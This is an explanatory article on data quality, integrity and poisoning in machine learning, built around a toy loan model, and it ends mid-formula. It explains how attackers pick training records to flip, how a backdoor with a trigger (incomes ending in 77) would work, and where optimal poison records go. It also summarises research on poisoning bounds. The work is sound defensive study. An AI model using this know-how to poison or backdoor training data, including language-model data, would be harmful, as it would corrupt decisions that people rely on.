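# Data quality as a security property in machine learning

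## What do data quality and data integrity mean in machine learning?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program works out its decision rule from recorded examples, called training data, instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. Banks use it to decide on loans, and email providers use it to catch spam. The large language models behind chatbots are made the same way on a far larger scale. Flaws in the training data can end up in the rule, and anyone who can change the data has some influence over the rule.

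Data managers are responsible for data quality, meaning whether records are correct, complete and consistent with each other. Security engineers control who can read and alter the records. These jobs are mostly separate for an ordinary database, but they overlap in machine learning because a wrong record affects the model in the same way whether someone entered it by mistake or deliberately. The US National Security Agency issued *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance states that since a model takes its logic from its data, controlling the data amounts to controlling the logic.

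Three separate claims connect data quality to security: poor data leads to poor decisions, makes a system easier to attack, and attracts attackers. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true of a given dataset while the others are false. All three depend on what "quality" and "integrity" mean, and the meaning of "integrity" in particular is less settled than it looks.

### A model learned from eight loans

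Suppose a bank keeps these records of past loans. The example is fictional and far smaller than anything a lender would use.

| Record | Age | Annual income | Existing debt | Debt as share of income | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | $30,000 | $3,000 | 10% | repaid |
| 2 | 27 | $32,000 | $16,000 | 50% | defaulted |
| 3 | 35 | $48,000 | $12,000 | 25% | repaid |
| 4 | 38 | $40,000 | $24,000 | 60% | defaulted |
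| 5 | 45 | $60,000 | $18,000 | 30% | repaid |
| 6 | 51 | $55,000 | $24,750 | 45% | defaulted |
| 7 | 58 | $70,000 | $14,000 | 20% | repaid |
| 8 | 63 | $36,000 | $12,600 | 35% | repaid |

The last column is the label, the answer the model has to learn to predict. The other columns are features, the facts the bank has when somebody applies.

The simplest useful model here contains one number, a cutoff for debt as a share of income. It approves applicants below the cutoff and refuses the rest. The training program tries a cutoff between each pair of neighbouring values, counts how many of the eight past loans it would have got wrong, and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. A cutoff of 22.5% gets three wrong, because the borrowers in records 3, 5 and 8 repaid with debt above that share. A cutoff of 40%, halfway between records 8 and 6, gets none wrong, so the model uses 40%. A new applicant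 who earns $50,000 and owes $19,000 has a debt share of 38% and gets the loan.

The 40% threshold came from the records, mostly from two of them, and not from anyone at the bank. If record 8 had been labeled "defaulted", the best threshold would have been 32.5%, midway between 30% and 35%, and the bank would have refused the applicant at 38%. A real credit model has many more features, and a large neural network has billions of adjustable numbers instead of a single threshold, but training still means adjusting the numbers until the predictions fit the examples. The program cannot check whether the borrower in record 8 really repaid, because it has only the label in the last column.

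### Accuracy, completeness and consistency

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the standard definitions. ISO/IEC 25012, *Software engineering* (2008), sets out a general quality model for data that a computer system keeps in a structured format. Cooper's *Mind the Gap* discusses each of the model's fifteen characteristics. Of these, accuracy, completeness and consistency matter most for a training set.

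Data accuracy is the degree to which data correctly represent the true value of what they describe in a specific context of use. It differs from model accuracy, the share of a model's predictions that are judged correct, which can be high even when the labels used to measure it are wrong. *Accuracy*, an entry on a reference site for the ISO 25000 standards, divides data accuracy into two aspects. Syntactic accuracy is closeness to the set of values that count as well-formed, so "defualted" in the outcome column fails it. Semantic accuracy concerns meaning, so "defaulted" fails it if the borrower in record 8 repaid. A program with a list of permitted words will catch the misspelling, but catching the false entry requires knowing what the borrower did.

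In 25012, completeness is the degree to which a record has values for all the attributes it should have, and to which all the related records are present. A missing row is harder to spot than a blank income field, because nothing marks where it should have been. Cooper adds that a feed can be complete with respect to its own source and still cover only part of the domain, as when a company has four customer systems that each hold part of what it knows about a customer. NATO's *data completeness* glossary entry reproduces a related ISO definition, under which a dataset is complete when it contains everything necessary for an intended use. By that definition, the eight loans are incomplete for judging applicants in their seventies, because no record describes one, even though every cell in the table is filled.

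Consistency is freedom from contradiction, both within the records about one thing and across comparable records. If the bank's payments ledger shows record 8 as paid in full and the training table has it as a default, at least one of them is wrong. If seven incomes are annual and one is monthly, each figure may be correct, but the program will compute a debt share twelve times too high from the monthly one. ISO's *Data quality* (2022), the vocabulary for a separate family of standards, gives the example of a dataset that mixes date formats. Most entries can be converted to a single format afterwards, but "04-05-20" is ambiguous and can't be resolved without information from outside the data. Consistent data can also be inaccurate, for example if the ledger and the training table both copy the same clerk's mistake.

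The two bodies have since extended the list for machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), part 2 of the 5259 series, still lists accuracy, completeness and consistency first, and adds nine characteristics that 25012 does not list separately, including balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness. Several of these could be counted as completeness in a wider sense, which covers the groups and topics in a dataset as well as its cells and rows. For example, a table with many records but none for young borrowers lacks data that a lender needs, so it can fairly be called incomplete.

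### Fitness for use and conformity to a specification

How good data must be on each of these properties depends on its use. ISO defines quality as the degree to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements, and notes that the same data can therefore be good for one purpose and poor for another. In its example, the start time of a meeting in a calendar needs much less precision than the activation time of a propulsion unit on a spacecraft.

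A dataset can be judged on conformity, which means that it meets a written specification that somebody can check line by line, or on fitness for use, which means that it will do the job. ISO calls any unfulfilled requirement a nonconformity, and it calls a nonconformity related to an intended or specified use a defect. It notes that this difference matters legally in product liability disputes. Conformity and fitness for use are close in principle, because ISO counts even implied expectations as requirements, but in practice people check the requirements they have written down.

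The loan table shows that meeting a specification is different from being fit for a purpose. Suppose the bank's specification requires no empty fields, incomes in whole dollars, and an outcome of either "repaid" or "defaulted". All eight records conform, but the table has no outcomes for people the bank turned away, because they had no loan to repay. The table is therefore a complete history of the bank's lending but lacks data needed to judge all applicants, and nothing in the specification covers that omission. If someone had instead typed the ages as words, every record would break a rule requiring digits, but the 40% threshold would be just as good because the model does not use age.

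The final draft of ISO/IEC 5259-2 ties each data quality requirement to a "data usage scope", a description of how and where the data serve a particular machine-learning task. Each requirement consists of a property of the data and acceptance criteria relative to that scope. This approach seems right, but it means that resistance to someone trying to manipulate the model is a requirement only if someone specifies it. For example, if the scope describes ordinary lending to ordinary applicants, the criteria will cover only that.

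### Two senses of integrity

The two professions most often misunderstand each other over the word "integrity." In data management, it means that the data are correct and consistent. Database designers enforce it with rules, such as requiring that every loan have a unique identifier, every repayment refer to an existing loan, and the outcome column accept only two words. A failing disk that turns $36,000 into $86,000 breaks integrity in this sense, even though nobody intended harm. Some writers use the word more broadly, as a synonym for data quality.

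In security, integrity is one of the properties a defender protects, along with confidentiality and availability. It means that the data have not been changed without authorisation and, usually, that they come from their stated source. It does not require the data to be true, so a false statement that reaches the reader exactly as its author wrote it has full integrity.

A footnote in the joint guidance, drawing on a US intelligence community lexicon, defines integrity as the degree of trust that data earn through their "provenance, pedigree, lineage and conformance with all business rules" about how they relate to other data. This definition covers both the security engineer's concern with provenance, pedigree and lineage and the database designer's concern with business rules. For data in transit, the definition narrows to the degree to which they have "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly"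 by a person or by a non-person entity such as a program.

This definition is a fine summary of what an organisation would like to have, but it is awkward to measure. A table with no record of tampering can still break the business rules, and a forged table can satisfy them all, so a single "degree" of trust does not show which problem is present. "Unexpectedly" is also less precise than "without authority", because it covers changes caused by a failing disk and may exclude an insider's harmful edit that looks like routine work.

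Integrity is not among the fifteen data quality characteristics in ISO/IEC 25012. The closest characteristics in Cooper's account are credibility, which includes the truthfulness of origins, and traceability, an audit trail of who has accessed the data and what they changed. The machine-learning standard, ISO/IEC 5259-2, has twenty-three characteristics and also omits integrity. It has no heading for confidentiality, which 25012 did include. An organisation could work through ISO/IEC 5259-2 item by item and produce a thorough report that mentioned tampering only under traceability or auditability, if at all.

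Using "integrity" only in its security sense removes the confusion. Integrity then means assurance that data come from their stated source and that nobody has changed them without authority. "Accuracy" can refer to correctness, and "consistency" to coherence.

### Four histories of one record

Accuracy and integrity can vary independently. The borrower in record 8, for example, did in fact repay. Suppose the bank protects its table with a cryptographic hash, a strong kind of checksum. The hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same code. The bank computes the hash as soon as the clerk has entered the records, stores it somewhere safe, and computes it again just before training.

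| What happened to record 8 | Recorded outcome | Accurate? | Free of unauthorised change? | Hash matches? | Threshold learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk entered it correctly and nobody touched it | repaid | yes | yes | yes | 40% |
| The clerk entered the wrong outcome and nobody touched it | defaulted | no | yes | yes | 32.5% |
| The clerk entered it correctly and an intruder changed it | defaulted | no | no | no | 32.5% |
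| The clerk entered the wrong outcome and an employee without authority put it right | repaid | yes | no | no | 40% |

The clerk's mistake and the intruder's edit leave the same eight rows, and so produce the same model. The intruder's version is plausible, since a borrower with debts at 35% of income might well default. Inspecting the finished table could not separate the two, because they differ only in how the error got there, which the table doesn't record. The bank's hash check does separate them, but it also passes the clerk's mistake and flags the employee's correction. In every case, the quality of the lending rule depends on whether the data are accurate, regardless of whether the hash matches.

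A matching hash therefore shows that a file is the same one somebody hashed earlier, but not that its contents are correct. If the intruder had altered the file before the bank computed the hash, every later check would still have matched. The same limit applies to content credentials, which are signed metadata that record where a picture or other media file came from and how it has been edited. The NSA quotes a warning that such metadata alone do not let anyone determine whether the content is "true".

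The employee's correction improved the model, but the employee made it through a route into the data that the bank did not know was open, and the intruder can use the same route. Integrity is worth having, even when a breach does some good, because it rules out harmful changes later.

### What separates a mistake from an attack

The joint guidance notes that third-party data may contain inaccurate information "either unintentionally or through malicious intent". Intent is the basic difference between an error, which is a record that is wrong by accident, and an attack, which is an alteration somebody made to change what the model does.

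Intent also makes a more practical difference, because an attacker chooses which record to change. Flipping the loan outcome in record 1, 3, 4 or 7 and retraining leaves the threshold at 40%, which still makes the fewest mistakes, and the program treats the altered record as an exception. Flipping record 2 or 5 makes the old threshold tie with a new one, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties. Only flipping record 6 or 8, the two nearest the threshold, is certain to move it. A clerk's error that falls on a record at random has a two-in-eight chance of hitting one of those two. An attacker who has seen the table will always choose one of them, depending on what they want to achieve. Changing record 8 to "defaulted" lowers the threshold to 32.5%, so the program rejects good customers, while changing record 6 to "repaid" raises it to 47.5%, so the program accepts bad ones.

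This contrast is not absolute, because honest errors are often not random. A clerk who believes that a late payment counts as a default will mislabel mainly borrowers who struggled and then paid, many of whom are close to the boundary between default and repayment. Such honest mistakes could do as much damage as a competent attack, which is one reason intent is so hard to infer from the data.

### The main kinds of attack

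Data poisoning is the deliberate adding, changing or removal of training data in order to alter the resulting model. It has three common aims:

- General degradation, where the attacker wants the model to do badly on everything. Wrong labels scattered through the loan table would leave no threshold that fits well, and the bank would lose money or give the system up.
- A targeted error, where the attacker wants a particular wrong decision and would prefer that nothing else change much. An applicant with debts at 46% of income needs only record 6 to read "repaid".
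- A backdoor, where the attacker plants behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Somebody might add records of heavily indebted borrowers whose incomes all end in 77, every one marked "repaid". A model flexible enough to pick up the pattern would approve anybody who wrote such an income on the form, and would treat all other applicants normally. The one-threshold model is too simple to hold a backdoor.

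An attacker can poison training data without breaking in or creating a false record. Suppose the borrower in record 8 is part of a scheme and defaults on purpose. The bank truthfully records the default, and the hash matches because nobody tampers with the file. The record is accurate and has its integrity, but it still poisons the model by lowering the threshold to 32.5%. Defaulting on a real loan is an odd way to attack a bank, but the equivalent attack takes little effort when a model learns from material the public can supply, such as web pages or product reviews.

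In an evasion attack, the attacker manipulates the input at the moment of decision so that the model gets it wrong, without changing the training data or the model. For instance, the attacker might leave a debt off the application so that the stated share comes out at 39%. In image recognition, the attacker might alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice.

Privacy attacks work in the opposite direction, using the model to learn about its data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a person's record was in the training set. NSA describes model inversion as analysing a system's outputs to uncover details of the data behind it. The loan model is vulnerable to a small version of this. An outsider can find the 40% threshold by submitting trial applications until the decision changes. If the outsider knows that the nearest default stood at 45%, and that the program sets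 the threshold halfway between that default and the nearest repaid loan, they can calculate that the repaid loan stood at 35%, which reveals private information about one borrower's finances.

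## How do errors in training data change a model's decisions?

In the eight-loan model, a wrong record either moves the single threshold or has no effect. A model that learns from thousands of records responds more gradually. It uses how often similar borrowers repaid to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay, and the bank approves the applicant if the estimate is above a cut-off. This example assumes a cut-off of one half, although a real lender would set it higher. An error in the data changes a decision when it moves an applicant's estimate across the cut-off.

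### Wrong labels

Suppose that borrowers of some kind have a true probability p of repaying, and that the bank enters a share η (eta) of outcomes wrongly, at random, whatever the outcome was. The entries that read "repaid" come partly from borrowers who repaid and have a correct record, p(1 − η), and partly from borrowers who defaulted and have a wrong one, (1 − p)η. Together they give

recorded rate = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p.

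With p = 0.8 and η = 0.2, the recorded rate is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A model with plenty of data will learn 0.68, which is the wrong probability but leads to the right decision because it is still above one half. The decision stays right for every borrower as long as η is below one half, because random flips then move the recorded rate closer to 0.5 but never past it. If p is exactly 0.5, the recorded rate is also 0.5.

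Random label errors shrink the margin, the distance between the estimate and the cut-off, by a factor of 1 − 2η, where η is the fraction of labels flipped. In the example, flipping a fifth of the labels reduces the margin from 0.3 to 0.18. A smaller margin makes a wrong decision more likely when there are few records. Suppose a simple model finds the five most similar past borrowers and follows the majority. If the labels are right, there is a 6% chance that most of the five defaulted and the bank refuses a good customer. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the chance of refusal is 19%. With 25 similar borrowers, the figures are 0.04% and 3%. More data can therefore make up for random label errors, though the bank may need a lot more.

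Suppose a clerk records late payments as defaults, so that a share ρ (rho) of the borrowers who repaid are labeled as defaulters, while every true default is labeled correctly. If a borrower's true probability of repaying is p, the recorded repayment rate for such borrowers is (1 − ρ)p. A bank that lends only when the recorded rate exceeds one half then requires a true probability above 1/(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.3, the bank refuses everyone below 0.714, including many people who are more likely than not to repay. With ρ = 0.5, the recorded rate can't exceed one half, so the bank refuses everyone.

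| True probability of repaying | Recorded rate, 20% random flips | Recorded rate, 30% of repaid loans marked as defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74, approve | 0.63, approve |
| 0.8 | 0.68, approve | 0.56, approve |
| 0.7 | 0.62, approve | 0.49, refuse |
| 0.6 | 0.56, approve | 0.42, refuse |
| 0.4 | 0.44, refuse | 0.28, refuse |

Collecting more records here only makes the model more confident in the wrong rate. If the clerk works at one branch and the model can distinguish between branches, the cut-off moves only for that branch's customers.

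The result for random flips also depends on a cut-off of one half. If a share η of labels is flipped, a borrower needs a true repayment probability of (t − η)/(1 − 2η) to reach a recorded rate of t. If the bank wants a 90% chance of repayment and 5% of its labels are wrong, it will in effect demand 94%. If 10% are wrong, it will demand 100% and lend to almost nobody. The bank could use the formula to lower its cut-off and correct for this, but it would first have to measure its error rate.

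Errors in the features usually do less harm than errors in the label. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) summarises experiments by Quinlan from 1986 that suggested this. A table has many features but only one label, so if somebody types an income wrongly, the borrower's debts and repayment history may still carry much of the same information. Random feature errors also tend to blur a rule more than they bias it. The borrowers with a recorded debt share of 35% will include some whose true share is 20% and some whose true share is 50%, so the link between debt and default looks weaker in the data than it is.

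### Missing values

Gaps in training data do little damage if they occur at random. A bank might have records of 1,000 similar past borrowers, of whom 400 repaid and 600 defaulted. If a disk fault erases half the outcomes at random and the bank drops the incomplete rows, about 200 repaid loans and 300 defaults remain. The repayment rate is still about 40%, so the bank still refuses such applicants, and the only loss is some precision in the estimate. Statisticians call such values "missing completely at random" because the chance of a gap does not depend on any value in the data, recorded or not.

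Suppose instead that the bank lost track of half of the defaulters when they moved away, and never recorded their outcomes. Dropping the incomplete rows leaves 400 repaid loans and 300 defaults. The repayment rate is now 57%, so the bank approves. The decision has reversed even though only 300 outcomes are missing, compared with 500 in the harmless case.

If the table keeps all of the repaid loans but only a share k of the defaults, the recorded repayment rate is p/(p + k(1 − p)), where p is the true probability of repayment. A cut-off of one half then approves every borrower whose true probability is above k/(1 + k), which is one third when half of the defaults are missing. As with one-sided label errors, the size of the table makes no difference. Ten times as many borrowers, with the same share of defaults missing, will give the same 57%.

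A missing feature can mislead a model in a similar way. Some applicants leave the debt field blank because they owe a lot. Suppose the average stated debt share is 30%, and the applicants who left the field blank actually owe 55%. A common remedy is to fill each gap with the average, which groups these heavily indebted borrowers and their defaults with the moderate ones. The model then overestimates the risk of a 30% debt share, including for applicants who report that figure honestly. A new applicant with large debts can also leave the field blank and be assessed as if their debt share were 30%.

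The bank could instead treat "blank" as a separate value, so that the model can learn that applicants who leave the field blank default more often. This often works better, but only while people keep leaving the field blank for the same reason. If the bank makes the field optional, careful customers will skip it too, and the model will reject them.

The bank also creates a gap in its own data, because it never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. If its lending rule wrongly refuses everyone in a group, the bank never gets the repayment records that would have corrected the rule.

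### Mixed units and inconsistent names

Suppose someone enters the income in record 8 of the loan table as $3,000, the monthly figure, instead of $36,000. The debt of $12,600 becomes 420% of income instead of 35%, in a record marked "repaid". No useful threshold fits that record, so the training program counts it as one mistake and puts the threshold midway between the nearest remaining records on either side, at 30% and 45%. The threshold falls from 40% to 37.5%, and the bank refuses the applicant with a debt share of 38%.

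The error of a factor of twelve has only a mild effect here because this model uses only the order of the values. It would do much more damage to a model that uses averages. For example, a model might compare an applicant's debt share with the average among borrowers who repaid and the average among those who defaulted, then predict the outcome whose average is closer. In the correct table these averages are 24% and 52%. The unit error raises the first to 101%, so borrowers who repaid now appear more indebted than those who defaulted. As a result, the model approves anyone with a debt share above 76% and refuses everyone else.

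Mixing annual and monthly incomes causes wrong decisions even if every entry is correct. If the training table has annual incomes and a new web form asks for monthly ones, the bank will refuse anyone whose true debt share is over 3.3%. If both used monthly incomes, the decisions would be the same as if both used annual ones. All the shares would be twelve times larger, so the threshold would be 480%, and the applicant at 38% would show up as 456% and get the loan.

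Inconsistent names for the same thing, such as "New York" and "NYC" in a column of cities, split one group of customers into several smaller groups. The model then bases its estimate for each group on fewer records, and a rare spelling may have hardly any.

### Experiments on damaged data

The effect of these faults depends on the model and the dataset. To measure it, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, damaged nine datasets by known amounts and ran fifteen common algorithms on the results. Five of the algorithms sort cases into classes, five predict a number, and five group similar cases without using labels. The experiments covered six properties: label accuracy, feature accuracy, completeness, consistency of names, duplicate records, and the balance between classes.

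For the classifiers and the models that predict numbers, the group set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing. It then damaged the training part, the test part or both, mostly in steps of a tenth, and averaged the results of five runs with different random choices. Damaging only the test part simulates using a model trained on clean data to process messy data. The group scored classifiers by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of cases assigned to a class that belong there with the share of that class's cases that the model finds.

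Most classifiers lost no more than 10% of their F1 score when up to 20% of the training labels were wrong. The polluting program replaced labels at random, which should leave the cut-off unchanged, and the shape of the decline is consistent with that. On 7,032 customer records from a fictional telephone company, the linear models held up until about half the labels were wrong and then fell steeply. On 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made in the 1970s, the decline was closer to a straight line from the start, perhaps because a shrinking margin matters more in a small dataset. Once the fraction of correct labels was no higher than one divided by the number of classes, every classifier did worse than guessing in proportion to the class sizes. With two classes, this happens when η reaches one half.

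The classifiers also tolerated up to 40% of values missing from the training data without a significant loss of performance. When values were missing only from the test data, performance fell faster and ended below that of a program that always predicts the most common class. Models that predict a number, such as a house price, did badly with missing values in all three arrangements. However, Budach and colleagues removed values completely at random. The 40% figure therefore applies only to this harmless kind of gap, and not to cases such as a bank missing data specifically about customers who defaulted.

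In the consistency experiments, adding up to four alternative spellings for each category made little difference to most models, and the paper concludes that data scientists could skip unifying them without hurting a classifier much. A similar caveat applies here, because the polluting program changed only names and categories. The paper defines all numbers and dates as consistent, so the experiments did not test errors such as a monthly income in an annual column.

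Feature errors had the least consistent effects. On the German loans, a little noise reduced a small neural network's performance by more than 10%, while other models barely changed. Linear regression often did well. According to the paper, this was because the noise in numerical features was symmetrical around the true value and largely cancelled out. If people tended to overstate their income, those errors would not cancel out. Duplicates mattered mainly in the small loan dataset, where they gave a few borrowers too much weight.

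Many of the models performed better when the training and test data had the same fault than when only the test data had it. In *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines*, Nevin and colleagues (2025) studied the related case in which training and test data are cleaned differently. They fitted more than 6,000 regression models and found that a mismatch could meaningfully change performance and change which model looked best. Sometimes it improved the test score, which they had not expected.

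*The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025) extended the Potsdam experiments to 19 algorithms, keeping the same six properties and three arrangements. The Quantum Record's *Cleaning the Mirror* reports a total of ten datasets and nearly 5,000 experiments. Both the original and the extended study used tabular data and fairly standard algorithms, so neither supports a claim about language models.

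A study of real errors also gives some support for roughly the same ranking. For the CleanML benchmark, which Budach and colleagues cite, Li and colleagues cleaned faulty datasets instead of damaging good ones. Repairing missing values and wrong labels was more likely to improve a classifier than removing duplicates or inconsistencies.

### Errors in the test data

An organisation measures a model's accuracy by checking its predictions against records kept out of training, so errors in those records make the score wrong. For two classes and random errors, the formula for flipped labels applies again, and a model that is right in a share a of cases will appear to be right in η + (1 − 2η)a of them, where η is the share of test labels that are wrong. A model with 90% accuracy scores 74% when a fifth of the test labels are wrong. In the Potsdam experiments, when 40% of the telephone company's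 test labels were wrong, the classifiers looked worse than a trivial baseline although they were actually much better. A company might have scrapped them because of that result.

Test errors that follow a pattern can change which of two models scores higher, whereas random errors leave the better model ahead. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for naturally occurring label errors in ten test sets that researchers commonly use to compare models of images, text and sound. They used a program to flag examples for which a trained model confidently predicted a different label. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. The researchers counted an example as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with its label.

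On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of doodles. The figure was about 6% for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. These are lower bounds because the workers saw only what the program had flagged. Experts who also checked a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures found label problems in 16% of them, which raises the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. More than half of the problems in that sample were pictures that fit two labels equally well, so calling many of those labels "wrong" is a slight overstatement.

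Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting label errors in ImageNet hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But the ranking changed greatly when they scored the models only on images whose labels people had been able to correct. On those images, NASNet-large, a big model, ranked first with the original, wrong labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. If about 9% of a test set's examples had such correctable errors, instead of the 2.9% in ImageNet, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

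One explanation is that a larger model learns the labellers' habits along with the subject, and is marked correct when it repeats their mistakes. The paper does not establish how much of this comes from the training data and how much from years of tuning models against the same test set. The choice of pictures may also have exaggerated the reversal. For ImageNet, the program that proposed the corrections relied on a ResNet-50, and the correctable pictures are those where people agreed with its guess, which favours models similar to a ResNet-50. The models are now old, and their exact ranking matters less than the mechanism.

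If a bank clerk records late payers as defaulters and the bank splits those records into training and test sets, both sets contain the same error. Borrowers with a 70% chance of repaying are then recorded as repaying only 49% of the time. A model that refuses them therefore scores slightly higher on the test than a model that lends to them, even though refusing them is the worse decision.

### Data cascades

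Faults that testing misses affect whatever people build on the model. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who build AI for high-stakes uses such as health and conservation. They define "data cascades" as compounding events in which an early problem with the data causes harm later. *Data Cascades in High-Stakes AI*, a set of notes on the paper, reports that 92% of those interviewed had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a project. According to the notes, cascades tend to start early, when people define and collect the data, and are hard to see as they happen.

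These are practitioners' accounts, and 53 interviews cannot establish how common cascades are across the industry. But they describe working conditions that controlled experiments leave out. The builder of a medical model has no clean run to compare results with, whereas the Potsdam researchers had one and knew exactly what they had damaged. A fault in how a clinic recorded its patients may be discovered only when the model makes bad predictions in use, after other people have built on the same data.

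### Random noise and malicious noise

The label formulas describe errors with a fixed pattern. Two theoretical results from the late 1980s give very different limits on how many errors a learning program can withstand, one for random errors and the other for errors chosen by an adversary.

Angluin and Laird studied random label errors. In their illustration, a new customs official watches searches in order to learn what smugglers look like, and now and then a search misses the contraband. The program has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and it picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. A rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers will disagree with the recorded labels at a rate of

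d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + (1 − 2η)d,

which is the earlier formula with d in place of p. The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees at the rate η. Let ε (epsilon) be the largest error that the official will accept. Any rule with a larger error disagrees at a rate above the correct rule's by more than ε(1 − 2η). With ε at 5% and a fifth of the labels wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 20% of the records and an unacceptable one with more than 23%. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the figures are 40% and 41%.

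Enough examples will reveal the gap, however small it is. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so learning with 40% wrong labels takes about nine times as many examples as learning with 20%. The gap vanishes only when half the labels are wrong, because each label is then no better than a coin toss. With fewer wrong labels, learning is possible in principle, but finding the best rule on a long list may take an impractical amount of computing.

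In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) studied training errors chosen by an adversary rather than by chance. Each example has probability β (beta) of coming from an adversary who knows the true rule and the state of the learning program, and who can supply any example with any label. They proved that for almost any set of candidate rules, no program can guarantee an error below ε unless β is less than ε/(1 + ε), however much data or computing power it has. For a target error of 5%, β must be below about 4.8%.

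The proof constructs two situations that give the program the same training data. Suppose a bank wants to misjudge fewer than 5% of good payers and fewer than 5% of bad ones, but doesn't know whether florists repay and bakers default, or the reverse. Suppose florists are in fact the ones who repay. Of every 100 genuine repaid loans, 5 belong to florists and 95 to people whose reliability is not in doubt. The adversary adds 5 false records of bakers repaying. Of every 100 genuine defaults, 5 belong to bakers, and the adversary adds 5 false records of florists defaulting. The bank ends up with 105 repaid loans and 105 defaults, and each set includes 5 florists and 5 bakers.

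If the reverse is true, the adversary plants the opposite records and the bank ends up with the same table, so no program can tell the two situations apart. However it classifies florists and bakers, it will misclassify at least 5% of the good or the bad payers in at least one of the two situations. The adversary supplied 5 records in every 105, or 4.8%, which is ε/(1 + ε) when ε is 0.05.

The example also explains why the two limits differ so much. Of the ten florists in the table, five are labeled "repaid" and five are labeled "defaulted". Half of these labels are wrong, which is the error rate at which Angluin and Laird found that learning fails. Random errors reach that rate among florists only if they reach it across the whole table. An adversary can leave the other 190 records alone and change only labels that decide between the two rules. The same number of random flips, spread over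 the whole table, would leave about 95% of the florists with the right label.

This worst-case limit rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible population of borrowers, but 4.8% malicious records will not necessarily ruin a particular model. Kearns and Li also show that a rule that comes close to the fewest disagreements on a large enough sample will, with high probability, meet the target if β is below ε/4, or 1.25% for a 5% target. Under the worst-case limit, an adversary who controls 1% of the data can be sure of forcing an error of only about 1%. Whether that is tolerable depends on who bears it, since the errors may all fall on one group of borrowers, such as florists.

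Accidental errors can also fall under the stricter limit. Kearns and Li considered faulty hardware and bad transmission lines as well as attackers, since such faults can corrupt data in ways that no simple random model describes. They also proved that the limit of ε/(1 + ε) applies to ordinary random label errors if the program learns from only one class of example. Suppose that the bank studies only its repaid loans, and that all of its defaulters are bakers. Each default that someone marks as repaid by mistake then adds a baker to the loans the bank studies, and 5 such errors in 105 loans are again enough to hide which group repays.

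## Which weaknesses in a dataset make it easier to poison?

Kearns and Li's limit describes the population that most favours an adversary. Most datasets favour the adversary less, and they differ widely in susceptibility, meaning how much damage a given amount of poison does to a model trained on them. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured these differences for linear models. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. The bank's debt threshold is the same kind of model with only one feature.

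### Linear models with 3% poison

The attacker in these experiments wanted to degrade the model's overall performance. They knew the clean data and the training method, and could add false records but not change or delete genuine ones. The number of false records was 3% of the number of clean ones, and each had to stay within the values the application allows, such as a pixel brightness between 0 and 1. The group ran four of the strongest published attacks against undefended models and recorded the highest error.

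The tasks were telling apart pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, pictures of dogs and fish (Dogfish), and spam from ordinary email (Enron), and predicting from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult). These are the results for a support vector machine, a common type of linear model:

| Task | Error without poison | Rise in error | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
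|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The paper also gives a figure of about 9 points for Dogfish, but that dataset has so few pictures that the result depends on which ones are counted. The four attacks did about equally well on each dataset, so most of the variation comes from differences between the datasets. On Enron, the poison caused errors at a rate more than ten times its share of the records.

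The last two columns combine three properties of the data, all measured on the totals that the model computes. Separation is the distance between the two classes' average totals. Spread is the standard deviation within the classes. The permitted range is the distance between the lowest and highest totals an allowed record can have. Susceptibility falls as separation increases, and rises with spread and the permitted range.

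For a single feature whose values follow a bell curve in each class, Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack exactly. The attacker puts all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. In the loan table, the poison would be records of borrowers with no debt who defaulted and borrowers with the largest debt the form accepts who repaid.

For many features they proved an upper bound instead. A support vector machine is trained to keep a total penalty, called the loss, as low as possible. A record well inside the correct side of the boundary adds nothing to the loss, while a record on the wrong side adds at least 1, and more the further away it lies. The error rate after the best attack is then at most

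average loss of the clean model on clean data + ε × largest loss that one permitted record can cause,

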